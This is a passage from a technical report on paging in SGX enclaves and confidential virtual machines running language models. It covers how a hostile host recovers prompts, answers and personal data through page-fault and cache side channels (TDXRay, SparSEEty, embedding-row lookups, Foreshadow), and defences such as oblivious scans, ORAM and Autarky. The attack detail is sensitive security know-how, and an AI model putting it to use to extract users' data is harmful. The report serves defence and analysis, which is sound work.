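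Suppose protected memory has room for three pages and a program reads pages A, B, C and D in a cycle. Memory is full after A, B and C. A least-recently-used (LRU) policy then evicts A to load D, but the program reads A next. The policy evicts B to reload A, and so on. Every read misses, although three quarters of the data would fit.

The best policy evicts the page that won't be needed for the longest time. To load D, it would evict C, so the next two reads, A and B, would find their pages in memory. In the long run, it misses one read in three. For a cycle of *N* pages and room for *K*, it misses a fraction (*N* − *K*)/(*N* − 1) of the reads. When *N* is in the millions, this fraction nearly equals the share of the model that doesn't fit.

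The table shows both policies applied to Llama 2 7B at 10 microseconds per fault. It counts only the weights and assumes the program reads all of them for every token.

| Share of the weights that does not fit | Faults per token, LRU | Time | Faults per token, best policy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 s | 0 | 0 s |
| 1% | 3.29 million | 33 s | 33,000 | 0.3 s |
| 10% | 3.29 million | 33 s | 329,000 | 3.3 s |
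| 50% | 3.29 million | 33 s | 1.65 million | 16 s |
| 99.3% (90 MB of protected memory) | 3.29 million | 33 s | 3.27 million | 33 s |

Under LRU, speed drops sharply as soon as the model outgrows protected memory. This is thrashing, and shrinking the model does not help until all of it fits. The choice of replacement policy matters most on a server where the model almost fits, and hardly matters on an early SGX processor because so little of the model fits.

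The image program in *Autarky* behaved in much this way. It faulted 408,500 times, almost exactly four times for every page of the decoded image, although the EPC could hold nearly half of the image at a time. It would have faulted about that often if it had gone over the image data four times and missed every page each time. The prototype evicted pages in the order it had loaded them, which has the same effect as LRU for a sequential read.

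Linux approximates LRU when choosing which enclave pages to evict. When submitting the code to the kernel, Sakkinen (2020) described it as choosing pages "in LRU fashion" from all enclaves on the system. According to the driver's source code (copyright Intel), the driver keeps evictable pages in a single list and adds newly loaded ones at the end. When free pages run low, it takes 16 pages from the front. If the program has accessed a page since the last scan, the driver clears the page's access flag and moves the page to the end of the list. Otherwise it evicts the page.

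Under this rule, pages in constant use, such as the inference program's code and its current activations, tend to stay in protected memory. Weights don't benefit, because the program reads each page of them only once per token. On its first scan, the driver finds nearly all the flags set and clears them. It then evicts the pages in the order they were loaded, which is also the order in which the program will next read them. If the program reads the weights in a strict cycle, it therefore misses on every page, just as it would under exact LRU. This is a deduction from the code, and a real run with several threads may keep a few more pages by chance.

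All enclaves share the list, so a model that fits on its own can begin to thrash when someone starts another enclave on the same machine.

The best policy normally requires knowledge of future page accesses, which no operating system has. A dense model always reads its weights in the same order, so the sequence of pages is known in advance. It would be enough to keep most of the weights in the EPC permanently and swap the rest through the small area left over. But none of the calls in the Linux kernel documentation lets an enclave keep chosen pages in the EPC, and Orenbach and colleagues had to modify the driver to do it. Changing the reading order is not much of an option either. A language model has to compute its layers in order, so it cannot go through its weights forwards and then backwards, as some numerical programs do with their data so that each pass starts with pages still in memory.

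### Adding and removing memory at run time

The first version of SGX fixed an enclave's set of pages before the enclave started, so the host had to load all of them in advance, including empty ones for data the program might never store. The second version, SGX2, lets an enclave grow and shrink while it runs. When the program touches an address in its range that has no page behind it, the host adds an empty page. The enclave has to confirm the page with the EACCEPT instruction before using it, so the host can't add a page unnoticed. To remove a page, the host marks it, the enclave confirms the change, and the host takes the page away.

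This mutual checking takes time. Dhanraj and colleagues studied it in 2025 with Gramine, the library that runs ordinary applications in enclaves. Adding a page requires at least three switches between the enclave and the operating system, or five if the page is added only when the program first touches it. Removing a page requires at least nine, because every core has to drop its old address translations. On their test machine, a first touch of new memory took about 8 microseconds in an ordinary process, while creating a page mapping in an SGX2 enclave took around 30. They found that using the feature straightforwardly slowed real applications, and much of their paper is about reducing that slowdown.

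The time needed to add pages is tolerable when a language model's memory grows slowly. Llama 2 7B adds 512 KiB, or 128 pages, to its KV cache for each token. At 30 microseconds per page, this takes about 4 milliseconds, which is little compared with the roughly 130 milliseconds a server needs to read the weights. Adding 3.29 million pages for the weights in the same way would take 99 seconds, but only once, when the model loads.

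With SGX2, an enclave no longer has to reserve room for the longest possible conversation from the start, and other enclaves can use the memory it gives back. SGX2 does not add protected memory, however. As Intel explains, the machine's firmware typically sets the size of the EPC at startup, and every page that an enclave gains comes out of that fixed stock. When no page is free, the Linux driver has to evict one first, by the procedure described above. An enclave will still thrash if the model's weights alone exceed the EPC.

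An enclave can also use the SGX2 instructions to do its own swapping, and Orenbach and colleagues built a version that does. To fetch a page, the host adds an empty one and the enclave decrypts the contents into it. To evict a page, the enclave and host first make it read-only, then the enclave encrypts and writes out the contents, and finally both complete the steps to remove it. The original EWB and ELDU instructions were more efficient, so the researchers used those for the rest of their tests. The enclave's own version does have one advantage for weights, because the software inside does the encryption and could therefore keep a single encrypted copy outside and drop unchanged pages without writing them again.

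### Private pages in virtual machines

Ordinary virtual machines can also contain SGX enclaves, and Linux then avoids some of the trouble that Chakrabarti and colleagues describe. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the host does not reclaim EPC pages it has given to guests of KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. Each guest has a fixed share of EPC, and only the guest's own operating system swaps pages within that share. The documentation advises operators to leave enough EPC for enclaves running directly on the host.

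In a confidential virtual machine, swapping can happen at two levels. The guest's operating system can move an application's pages to a virtual disk. The host does not handle these page faults, but it can observe the disk reads and writes, and the guest has to encrypt the swap space itself. Guest operating systems also tend to evict pages that haven't been used recently, so a model slightly too large for the guest's memory can thrash here too, with its speed limited by the disk.

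The hypervisor may also need to move or evict a guest's private pages. Under TDX it must call the TDX Module, which first blocks the page and ensures that no core still holds its address translation, much as SGX does. The Module can then relocate the page to another physical address with its contents intact. It can also remove the page, but the contents are lost and the guest must accept an empty page in its place. A separate function exports encrypted pages to move a whole virtual machine to another server.

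AMD's SEV-SNP firmware has commands to move a private page and to swap one out and back in, with encryption and an authentication tag. KVM has generally not used these commands for everyday memory management. It has kept the private memory of both TDX and SEV-SNP guests in place, so the server needs enough physical memory to hold all the memory the guest has accepted.

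## What page accesses reveal to the host

Encryption hides what is on a page, but the host can still find out which pages a program uses. For example, if a program looks up a word in a dictionary, the host can't read the word, but it may see which memory page the program accessed and infer the word from that. Adding protected memory ends the swapping caused by a shortage, but it doesn't prevent this leak, because a hostile host can trigger page faults at any time, even when the machine has memory to spare.

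### Faults on purpose

*Controlled-Channel Attacks* (Xu, Cui and Peinado, 2015) showed how a host can use its control over page tables to attack programs that were supposed to be safe from the operating system. The host marks a page as inaccessible although it is still in memory. When the program accesses the page, the processor reports a fault. The host records the page number, restores access and lets the program continue. The program still produces the correct result but takes longer.

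Xu and colleagues give the example of a function that greets men and women through separate routines. If the routines are on different pages, a single page fault reveals the user's gender. But a page often holds several routines or pieces of data, and SGX hides which part of the page was accessed. Xu and colleagues therefore used the order of the faults, and a sequence of two or three pages was usually enough to identify a particular access.

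The attack worked on prototypes of Haven, a system for running unmodified Windows programs in SGX enclaves, and InkTag, which relies on a hypervisor. It recovered complete text documents from a font renderer and a spell checker, and the outlines of pictures from an image library. Earlier side-channel attacks often had to average over many runs of the same computation to remove noise, which limited them to a few targets such as cryptographic keys. Page faults are exact, so a single run was enough to extract hundreds of kilobytes.

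Of the programs Xu and colleagues attacked, the spell checker is the most like a language model. It keeps its dictionary in a hash table. To look up a word, it computes a number from the word, uses the number to pick one of many short lists, and goes through that list until it finds the word. Different words lead to different sequences of pages, so an attacker who has the same dictionary can match each sequence to a word. Occasionally two words produce the same sequence, and in those cases Xu and colleagues used a statistical model of language to pick the likelier one.

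Confidential virtual machines have the same weakness. Under AMD's SEV-SNP, the hypervisor can revoke access to a guest's pages much as an operating system can with an enclave's. Intel made this harder in TDX by giving the TDX Module control of private address translation, but the hypervisor can still request that the Module block and unblock pages. In *TDXRay* (2026), Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues showed that these requests are enough to record which pages a guest accesses, and in what order. Their guest had 8 GB of memory on a machine with 128 GB, so nothing needed to be swapped, and adding more memory to the machine would not have prevented the attack.

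### Observing accesses without faults

The host operating system can observe an enclave's page accesses even if page faults are suppressed. *Telling Your Secrets without Page Faults* (Van Bulck, Weichbrodt and colleagues, 2017) describes two ways to do this. The operating system can read, at any time, the page-table flags it uses to choose which pages to evict. It can also examine the processor's cache, where each address translation leaves traces that show which part of the page table the processor read.

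Van Bulck and colleagues used these methods to recover session keys from Libgcrypt, a widely used cryptographic library, with little or no noise. The attacks bypassed several defences of the time that worked by keeping page faults from reaching the host. A low fault count inside an enclave is therefore weak evidence that nobody is monitoring its page accesses. Under TDX the host can't simply read the flags for private pages.

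### What a shortage of memory adds

When protected memory runs short, the host has to handle the page faults that swapping causes, so it learns which pages were missing even if it never attacks. An administrator, or someone who breaks into the machine later, might find a list of those pages in ordinary performance logs.

Such a list could let a host read the model's answer as it appears, if the host knows where the embedding table lies in memory. This table holds a row for each token, which the program uses to turn the token into a vector. In Llama 2 7B, a row holds 4,096 two-byte numbers, or 8 KiB, so every token in the vocabulary has at least one page that it shares with no other token. When an enclave thrashes, millions of pages of weights pass through protected memory between one output token and the next, so a row has usually been evicted by the time the program needs it again. Processing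 nearly every new token then starts with a fault on that token's own page. This is a deduction from the sizes and the eviction rule, not a measured result.

Keeping the embedding table in protected memory, which takes 262 MB for this model, would stop that leak to a passive host. A hostile host could still block the table's pages.

A shortage of protected memory also makes an attack harder to detect. Hornetz and colleagues suggest that software inside a confidential virtual machine could watch for an unusual number of page faults and cache misses. This works best where ordinary faults are rare. *SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that caused about 108 faults per token on a 7-billion-parameter model. When Llama 2 7B thrashes in an SGX enclave, it already causes 3.29 million faults per token, so another 108 would raise the total by 0.003%. A user who sees slow answers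 could also attribute them to the shortage rather than to an attack.

### Which accesses depend on the text

Most of a dense model's computation reveals very little about the prompt to the host. To multiply a vector by a matrix, the program reads the whole matrix, whatever numbers the vector contains. Two prompts with the same number of tokens therefore produce the same sequence of weight-page accesses. According to Jo and colleagues, this is why people have traditionally considered language models resistant to side channels.

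The trace of a dense layer can still expose the number and size of the matrices, which matters if the owner wants to keep the model's architecture secret. Stronger attacks may also expose the weights. Jo and colleagues cite work by Spielman and colleagues, who recovered model parameters from enclaves by combining page faults with single-stepping, in which the host interrupts a program after every instruction.

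Other parts of inference do depend on the text. How precisely a page number identifies an item depends on the item's size relative to a 4 KiB page. The table gives sizes calculated from the models' published dimensions, except for the tokenizer, where Hornetz and colleagues counted the entries and pages.

| Part | What determines the pages touched | Size of one item |
|---|---|---|
| Dense weights | The order of the layers | About 98,800 pages per layer (Llama 2 7B, 16-bit) |
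| Tokenizer's dictionary | The pieces of text in the prompt | About 59 entries to a page (Llama 3.2) |
| Embedding table | Each token of the prompt and the answer | 2 pages per token (Llama 2 7B, 16-bit) |
| Sparse feed-forward weights | Which neurons are active | 2 pages per neuron (Llama 2 7B, 16-bit) |
| Experts | The router's choices | About 3,500 pages per expert (MiniMax-M2, 8-bit) |
| KV cache | The number of tokens so far | 128 pages per token (Llama 2 7B, 16-bit) |

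An embedding row or a neuron fills whole pages, so a page number is enough to identify it. Dozens of entries in the tokenizer's dictionary share a page, so to identify one, an attacker needs either the order of several page accesses or a way to observe accesses at a finer scale than a page.

### Tokenizer lookups and TDXRay

Before a model processes a prompt, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens and looks up each token's number. llama.cpp, a popular open-source inference program, keeps its vocabulary in a hash table much like the spell checker's. The vocabulary is usually public, even when the owner has fine-tuned the model privately.

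TDXRay combines page faults with observations of the processor's cache. The faults show which pages of the vocabulary the tokenizer visits. The cache shows which 64-byte pieces of those pages the tokenizer read, because the host and the guest share the cache hardware, even though the host can't read the guest's data there. Together these usually identify the entry where each lookup ended. The tokenizer also looks up many fragments that are not in the final list of tokens, so the raw result contains these fragments as well as the prompt.

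Hornetz and colleagues tested the attack on a server with an Intel Xeon 6736P processor. The guest had one processor core and ran the 1-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 and Google's Gemma 3 in llama.cpp. The researchers sent the guest 500 single-sentence questions from a public dataset, and the attacker observed each question only once. They then used GPT-5 nano, a small language model from OpenAI, to separate the prompt from the noise in the observations.

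They scored each recovered prompt against the original by

*similarity* = 1 − edit distance ÷ length of the longer text

The edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. A 60-character question with three wrong letters would score 95%.

| | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity | 91.5% | 94.2% |
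| Questions recovered perfectly, of 500 | 287 | 316 |
| Questions with a similarity below 50% | 26 | 14 |

These averages reflect the whole chain of page faults, cache observations and clean-up by a language model. They don't show what page faults alone would achieve.

A second test gives a better idea of the harm. The researchers made up 500 personal profiles and counted how often each item appeared exactly in the raw output. They recovered the US Social Security number in 90.8% of the profiles with Llama 3.2 and 99.8% with Gemma 3, and complete credit card details (number, expiry date and security code) in 79.2% and 93.6%. They recovered longer items, such as home addresses, less often, partly because one wrong character counted as a failure.

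A user would be unlikely to notice the host observing page accesses. Under observation, tokenizing a test question took an average of 62 milliseconds with Llama 3.2 and 346 milliseconds with Gemma 3.

Before the attack, the host has to locate the vocabulary in the guest's memory. This took about six hours for Llama 3.2 and required the host to submit its own prompts. The location stays valid until the inference program restarts. The scores apply only if this stage succeeds, and they come from a guest that ran on a single core. A busy server that tokenizes many users' prompts at once might be harder to attack.

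Moving the model to a GPU would not help, because tokenization normally stays on the main processor. Moving pages between the processor and a GPU can also create another leak. But the hash table is a small part of the software, and Hornetz and colleagues also built a replacement whose lookups the host cannot tell apart.

### Embedding rows

After tokenization, the program fetches one row of the embedding table for each token of the prompt. It does the same for each token of the answer, because the model needs every new token as input for the next one. An observer of these fetches can therefore recover both the prompt and the answer, whereas the tokenizer test covered only the prompt.

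Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Said*, exploited these lookups with an unprivileged program running on the same computer as the model. The program monitored the processor's cache, and the attack involved neither a TEE nor page faults. In tests with llama.cpp, the recovered answers were on average 94.8% similar to the originals by edit distance, and the recovered prompts were 82.7% similar.

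Prompts were recovered less accurately than outputs because the program looks up prompt tokens almost simultaneously during prefill, so the attacker learns which tokens occur but not their order. During decoding, the program looks up tokens one at a time and at regular intervals. Gao and colleagues used this regular timing to filter out noise, and they trained language models to repair the recovered text.

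A host can see more than their program could, because page faults alone could identify which rows of a 16-bit embedding table are read. Quantization reduces this leak only slightly. At 8 bits, a row still takes 4 KiB, which is a full page. At 4 bits, about two rows share a page, so the attacker would have to choose between two candidate tokens, usually with very different meanings. Secure methods of embedding lookup exist, but they are somewhat slower.

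### Sparse activations and SparSEEty

The feed-forward part of a layer expands each token's vector into a longer list of numbers, one for each "neuron", and then multiplies this list by a second matrix to bring it back to the original length. In some models, an activation function called ReLU sets every negative number in the longer list to zero. The weights for a neuron whose value is zero contribute nothing to the result, so a program can skip them to save time. But the text affects which neurons are zero, and therefore which weights the program reads.

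In SparSEEty, a hostile host watches these reads through page faults. One neuron's weights take 8 KiB, or two pages, in most of the models tested, and a fault on either page shows that the neuron was active. Jo and colleagues needed to watch only 100 neurons, all in the first layer. Theoretically, 15 could distinguish 32,000 tokens, because 15 yes-or-no signals have 2^15 = 32,768 combinations. But neurons often respond to the same tokens, so the researchers chose a set whose signals overlapped as little as possible.

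The attacker later turns the signals into text on another machine that has a copy of the model. For each position, the model ranks next tokens by their likelihood given the text recovered so far. The attacker tries them in that order and accepts the first one that would have activated the same neurons. Xu and colleagues used the same method on ambiguous words in 2015, with a much weaker language model.

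Jo and colleagues ran PowerInfer, an inference program that exploits sparsity, in an Intel TDX guest with 16 virtual processors and 32 GB of memory. The server had two Xeon Gold 6548Y+ processors and 1 TiB of memory, so memory was again plentiful. They tested five models with roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters on samples from five datasets, including medical and legal texts. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures how many short token sequences two texts share and equals 1 for identical texts.

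When the host watched 100 neurons, the BLEU score was above 0.95 for every model and dataset. This slowed inference by 3.7% to 7.2%, compared with 33% to 114% when the host watched every neuron in the first layer. The BLEU scores are not comparable with TDXRay's percentages, which use a different measure and different texts. SparSEEty's advantages for an attacker are that it recovers the answer as well as the prompt and never requires the attacker to submit a prompt.

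When the researchers added private low-rank adapters that the attacker didn't have, the attack still scored at least 0.98 on four of the models with 200 neurons, and 0.91 on the fifth with 400. When they ran the more active half of the neurons on a GPU, where the host couldn't observe them, the attack scored perfectly on three models with only 50 neurons. It scored 0.90 on Nvidia's Nemotron-3-8B with 400, but its score on OPT-6.7b, an older model from Meta, fell to 0.03. Moving part of a model to a GPU may therefore provide anything from no protection to complete protection, depending on the model.

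The attack's errors look plausible. With 40 neurons, it recovered a prompt about "19 April 1984" correctly except for the year, which became 2001. An attacker cannot tell from the recovered text that the date is wrong. Such errors matter less to an attacker who wants to learn what someone asked about than to one who wants to steal a number.

SparSEEty works only if the attacker has the base model's weights and the inference program skips inactive neurons. The weights are easy to get if the owner fine-tuned a public model, but many inference programs don't skip inactive neurons. Two of the five models, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, don't use ReLU and have few exact zeros, so the researchers first changed PowerInfer to drop the smaller half of their activations. An operator who runs these two models in the usual dense way is not exposed. Turning sparsity off stops the attack, but Jo and colleagues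 report that sparse inference can be up to twice as fast as dense inference.

### Experts, sparse attention and the length of the answer

Mixture-of-experts models skip weights on a larger scale, and they do so in all the usual software. Each expert in MiniMax-M2 fills thousands of pages, so the host can easily tell which experts the program uses. The router can pick 8 of a layer's 256 experts in about 4 × 10^14 ways, far more than the number of tokens in any vocabulary. It doesn't use all these combinations equally, and similar words may go to the same experts, but the pattern over many layers could still narrow down the text a great deal.

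Jo and colleagues mention expert routing only briefly, and the attacks on it that they cite use requests that share a batch with the victim's, not page faults. Their result for neurons makes a leak through page accesses plausible, because a router's choices are also yes-or-no signals, but it doesn't show how much text an attacker could recover.

The model's answer is probably more exposed than the user's prompt. During prefill, a program usually gathers all the tokens that go to one expert and processes them together. If the router spreads its choices evenly, a 500-token prompt will use practically every expert in every layer, so the host can infer little about the words from the set of pages touched. During decoding for a single user, the host sees which eight experts each token uses. Batching several users together makes the experts used for each token harder to distinguish.

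With sparse attention, the program reads only some of the entries in the KV cache, so the host could also see which earlier parts of the conversation the model is using. These accesses don't reveal the words by themselves, but they may help an attacker who already has part of the text.

Even with a fully dense model, the host can tell how long an answer is, because the model goes through its layers once for every output token and the host can count the passes. The host can also estimate the prompt's length from the number of KV cache pages that the program fills during prefill. Length is harmless in many conversations, but if a medical model gives a short answer when a test is negative and a long one when it is positive, the host can infer the result. Timing can also reveal what a conversation is about. In a study by Carlini and Nasr, cited by Hornetz and colleagues, someone who only watched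 the network could sometimes learn the topic from how long the model took to respond.

### Foreshadow and the reloading of pages

The attacks above expose access patterns. Foreshadow (2018) exposed the contents of SGX pages, and SGX's own paging instructions made the attack much more powerful.

Foreshadow relied on a flaw in many Intel processors of the time. When a program tried to access a page that the page table marked as absent, the processor was supposed to stop and report a fault. But if the data was in the first-level (L1) cache, the processor could briefly continue with the real data before handling the fault. It then discarded the results, but left traces in the cache from which an attacker could reconstruct the data. The L1 cache holds enclave data unencrypted, so the flaw exposed any enclave data in it.

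When the host reloads an evicted enclave page, the decrypted contents pass through the L1 cache. The host could therefore bring secrets into the cache by evicting and reloading any page of an enclave, even when the enclave wasn't running. Researchers used the Foreshadow attack, which reads data from the L1 cache, to extract Intel's attestation keys. With such a key, an attacker could make an ordinary program pass for a genuine enclave, and users would send it their secrets.

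Intel fixed this flaw by updating the microcode, the processor's internal software, to clear the L1 cache when the processor leaves an enclave. With hyperthreading, two threads share a core and its L1 cache, so attestation on affected processors shows whether the owner has turned hyperthreading off. Intel also replaced the attestation keys, which lets a remote user reject a machine without the update. Later processors correct the flaw in hardware. None of these measures hides access patterns, because the host learns those from page faults that the processor reports correctly.

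### Who is responsible for the leak

Intel and AMD don't regard the leak of access patterns as a defect in their products. In *TDXRay* (2026), a security announcement responding to the research, Intel attributes the attack to software whose memory accesses depend on secrets. It calls the host's behavior "architecturally permitted observation" and advises developers to follow its guidelines for resisting side channels. AMD's *TDXRay* (May 2026) classes the techniques as known, documented and outside the threat model of SEV-SNP, and recommends code whose timing and memory accesses don't depend on secret data. Google's independent security review of TDX 1.5 excluded attacks that leak memory access patterns, although Google acknowledged the risk.

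The researchers agree that the threat model excludes these attacks but think users still need protection from them. Hornetz and colleagues argue that the exclusion leaves this protection to application developers, who lack practical tools even to measure what their programs leak. On a website about the attack, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) call it a known limitation that their work "makes concrete and quantifies against real workloads". They also want hardware changes. For example, TDX has no setting that stops the host from blocking and unblocking pages, although many guests never need to be moved or swapped.

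The vendors' advice made sense for the programs that SGX was first meant for. Xu and colleagues pointed out in 2015 that these were small security applications, whose developers could be expected to deal with side channels themselves. A hospital that runs llama.cpp in a confidential virtual machine, however, uses a large body of software that other people wrote for speed, and it probably chose a confidential virtual machine to avoid rewriting anything.

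The advice is much easier to follow for the tokenizer and the embedding table than for sparse activations and expert routing. The tokenizer and embedding table take up a small part of the running time, so a slower and safer version of each may add little to the total. Sparse activations and expert routing save time by not reading weights that the current token doesn't need. A program that read all the weights to hide its choice would lose that saving, and for MiniMax-M2 it would have to read more than 20 times as much per token.

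## Hiding page accesses from the host

Code is data-oblivious if its access pattern doesn't depend on secret data. A host that watches such code through page faults or the processor's cache sees the same sequence for every prompt of a given length. Dense layers already behave this way, so developers mainly have to rewrite the lookups that depend on the text, which they can do for today's processors. Other defences change what happens at a page fault or how the system swaps pages, and several need new hardware.

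### Reading the whole table

*Efficient Memory Side-Channel Protection for Embedding Generation in Machine Learning* (Umar, Marathe et al., 2025) compares several data-oblivious ways to turn a token into its vector inside an SGX enclave. The simplest is to read the entire embedding table for every token.

In Llama 2 7B, the token embedding table has 32,000 rows of 8 KiB each. To fetch row 17,000, the program goes through all the rows in order, setting a flag to 1 for the wanted row and 0 for the others. A processor instruction then uses the flag either to copy the row into the output buffer or to keep what is already there, and does the same work in both cases. An ordinary "if" statement would be unsafe because the host might observe which branch the program took.

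The scan reads 262 MB to obtain 8 KiB. But the model already reads about 13 GB of other weights for each output token, so the scan adds only 2% to the memory traffic.

During prefill, the program can avoid a separate scan for each token by treating the lookup as a matrix multiplication. It represents each token as a list of 32,000 numbers, all zero except for a one at the token's position in the vocabulary, and multiplies this list by the table to get the token's row. This takes 131 million multiplications per token, compared with 6.6 billion in the rest of the model, so it also adds about 2%. The program must include the zeros in the multiplication, because skipping them would again let the host see which part of the table it reads.

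### Oblivious RAM

For larger tables, oblivious RAM (ORAM) hides which row a program accesses by moving rows around after every access. In a version called Path ORAM, the program stores the rows in a binary tree, where each node is a bucket with room for four rows. The program assigns each row to a random leaf and keeps it either on the path from the root to that leaf or in a small temporary store called the stash.

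A tree with 8,192 leaves and 14 levels has room for the 32,000 rows. A lookup of row 17,000 works as follows:

1. The program consults a position map, which lists each row's current leaf, and finds, say, leaf 5,021.
2. It reads all 14 buckets on the path to leaf 5,021 into the stash and picks out row 17,000.
3. It assigns row 17,000 to a new random leaf, say 312, and updates the map.
4. It encrypts the rows again and writes them back along the same path, each as deep as its own leaf allows.

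If the next token is the same, the program reads the path to leaf 312. The host sees one random path after another and can't tell a repeated token from a new one. Each lookup moves 56 slots in and 56 out, or 896 KiB in total, which is less than 1/280 of a full scan. The tree takes about twice as much memory as the table because many slots are empty.

The position map and the stash are also tables, and ordinary lookups in them would leak the same information. The program therefore has to scan both in full, or keep the map in a smaller ORAM of its own. Path ORAM is slow because it rescans its stash for every bucket it writes back. Circuit ORAM puts only the wanted row into the stash and reads two extra paths to reorganize the tree. This let Umar and colleagues use a stash of 10 rows instead of 150.

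### Measured costs in a language model

Umar and colleagues first confirmed the leak. They put a 256-row table, a common size in recommendation systems, in an enclave on an Intel Ice Lake server. A program on another core timed its own reads from the shared cache to identify which row the enclave had fetched. The attacker knew the table's physical address, as a hostile operating system would.

They then tested the defences on GPT-2 medium, an older OpenAI language model with 355 million parameters and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The enclave had 64 GB of protected memory, so the model ran without swapping.

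Besides scanning and ORAM, they tried deep hash embedding, which computes a token's vector instead of looking it up. For token number *x*, the program calculates 2,048 values of the form ((*ax* + *b*) mod *p*) mod 1,000,000, each with its own constants. It rescales them to between −1 and 1 and passes them through four dense layers to produce the vector. The steps and memory accesses are the same for every token.

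The table shows the times for a single 256-token prompt. The last column is calculated from the others for an answer of 128 tokens.

| Method | Time to first token | Time per later token | Added time for the whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lookup | 183.7 ms | 37.2 ms | – |
| Full scan | 534.7 ms | 57.1 ms | 59% |
| Path ORAM | 3,355.5 ms | 51.5 ms | About 100% |
| Circuit ORAM | 250.8 ms | 38.6 ms | 5% |
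| Deep hash embedding | 190.0 ms | 38.9 ms | 5% |

With 12 prompts at once, Circuit ORAM's overhead rose to about 12% because it must handle lookups one at a time. Deep hash embedding added only about 2%, but it required fine-tuning the whole model and made it slightly worse at predicting text, with a perplexity of 15.0 instead of 14.6 (lower is better).

The ranking may be different for larger models. The embedding table makes up 14% of GPT-2 medium's parameters but 2% of Llama 2 7B's, so scanning it adds proportionally less work for the larger model. The researchers' scan covered about 10 GB per second during decoding. At that speed, scanning Llama 2 7B's table would take 26 ms, or 20% of the time a server needs to generate a token. A scan that used the full memory bandwidth would take close to the 2% calculated above.

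Deep hash embedding scales less well. The researchers made its layers twice as wide as the embedding. At that width, Llama 2 7B would need 235 million parameters to replace an embedding table of 131 million. Multiplying by the table would take less arithmetic, give exact results and require no retraining.

### An oblivious tokenizer

Umar and colleagues assume that the user's own device converts between text and tokens. This is often possible because many companies publish their tokenizers. If the server has to do the conversion, the vocabulary lookups need protection too.

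Hornetz and colleagues built a data-oblivious map to replace the ordinary lookup table for Llama 3.2's vocabulary. In a test on 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, tokenization took 53 to 369 times as long as with the ordinary table, but still only microseconds per token. A 500-token prompt would therefore take a few milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the time to run the model.

The map stores every entry at the same size. Llama 3.2's longest token takes 128 bytes, so smaller entries save memory but exclude some of the vocabulary. A limit of 32 bytes excluded 3,976 tokens, which accounted for 0.0018% of the tokens in a large sample of text. A limit of 8 bytes excluded 10%.

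The researchers ran this benchmark on a desktop processor outside TDX and did not repeat their attack against the new tokenizer. The map hides which entry each lookup reaches, but the number of lookups may still depend on the text, because a tokenizer tries different fragments for different words. The researchers also considered a secret, randomized hash function, which would add less overhead, but they don't consider it a complete solution because an attacker might recover the secret or find a way around it.

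### Masking and suppressing faults

In *Preventing Page Faults from Telling Your Secrets* (2016), Shinde, Chua and colleagues applied the idea of data-oblivious code to whole pages. Their compiler changes a program so that it accesses the same pages in the same order for every secret input. For example, one encryption routine used a table that crossed a page boundary, so which page it accessed revealed something about the key. The protected version accesses both pages every time.

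Without optimization, the protected programs ran about 705 times slower on average and up to 4,000 times slower. When developers pointed out where the compiler could save work, the overhead fell to at most 29%. The tests covered only cryptographic routines, and the compiler supported only a subset of C and C++. Masking needs no new hardware, and it also works against an attacker who observes page-table flags instead of faults, because the flags would also be the same for every input. But it hides only which page the program reads, so an attacker who also watches the cache, as in TDXRay, could still see which part of the page is read.

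*T-SGX* (Shih, Lee and colleagues, 2017) instead keeps page faults from reaching the host. It uses Intel's Transactional Synchronization Extensions (TSX), which let a processor run a group of instructions as a unit, called a transaction. If a page fault occurs during a transaction, the processor undoes the group and jumps to a handler inside the program without notifying the operating system. The handler can end the program if it finds that a page is missing. The T-SGX compiler splits a program into transactions small enough for the processor's first-level cache and puts the code that connects them on a separate page, the only page where the host can still see faults.

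T-SGX slowed a set of benchmark programs by 50% on average and worked on existing processors with TSX. But attacks by Van Bulck and colleagues got around it the same year because they don't need page faults. T-SGX is also a poor fit for models larger than protected memory, because it can't distinguish an attack from ordinary swapping, so everything has to stay in protected memory. Hornetz and colleagues later found that a malicious host can use a TSX transaction to test whether a confidential virtual machine's data is in the first-level cache.

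### Letting the enclave choose its pages

Autarky (2020), the proposal whose paging measurements appear earlier, would let an enclave swap safely by changing SGX itself. Orenbach and colleagues propose three changes:

- When a fault occurs, the processor tells the host only that the enclave needs attention, and hides the page number.
- The host can't resume the enclave until the enclave's own fault handler has run, so the enclave learns of every fault.
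- The processor treats a page as missing unless its access flags are already set, so the host can't learn anything by clearing them and checking later.

The enclave then selects which pages must stay in protected memory. If the host removes one of them and the program tries to access it, the enclave treats this as an attack and stops. The host learns that the program touched one of the removed pages, but not which one. A user can notice repeated attempts because each restart requires a new attestation.

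When memory is short, the enclave may still have to ask the host for pages, and those requests can reveal which pages it uses. Orenbach and colleagues tested several policies in Autarky to address this. Limiting the rate of page faults works with unmodified programs and slowed 14 benchmark programs by 6% on average, but it only bounds the leak. A program can also group pages into clusters and always fetch a whole cluster, so the host can't tell which page in it was needed. With one cluster per dictionary, a spell checker revealed the language but not the word, and checked 12,800 words per second instead of 16,000. ORAM gives the strongest protection. Autarky sped it up by keeping recently used pages in a cache that the host couldn't observe, and in one test the same ORAM without this cache was 232 times slower.

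Small clusters would protect an embedding table poorly. Ten pages hold only five of Llama 2 7B's rows, so an attacker would have five candidate tokens at each position, and could usually pick the most likely one with another language model. The table should be a single cluster or stay in protected memory. The dense weights need neither precaution, because matrix multiplication accesses them in a pattern that doesn't depend on secrets. Orenbach and colleagues give it as an example of such a pattern, and let the host swap these pages as usual.

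The Autarky prototype ran on unmodified processors, so it could be used to test the design's speed but was still open to the attack. The design also doesn't address observation through the cache.

Intel's later work on TDX has concentrated on single-stepping attacks. Hornetz and colleagues recount that researchers defeated Intel's first countermeasure by slowing the processor down. Intel replaced it with one that counts instructions. Other researchers defeated that one in 2025, although their attack took about 3.7 milliseconds per step. Intel has announced plans to fix this too, but stopping single-stepping doesn't hide page accesses. Hornetz and colleagues propose a way to stop the host from blocking pages, and a cache that treats the host's and guest's data as separate even at the same physical address. Both would require changes to TDX, and nobody has measured their overhead.

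### Making the swapping itself oblivious

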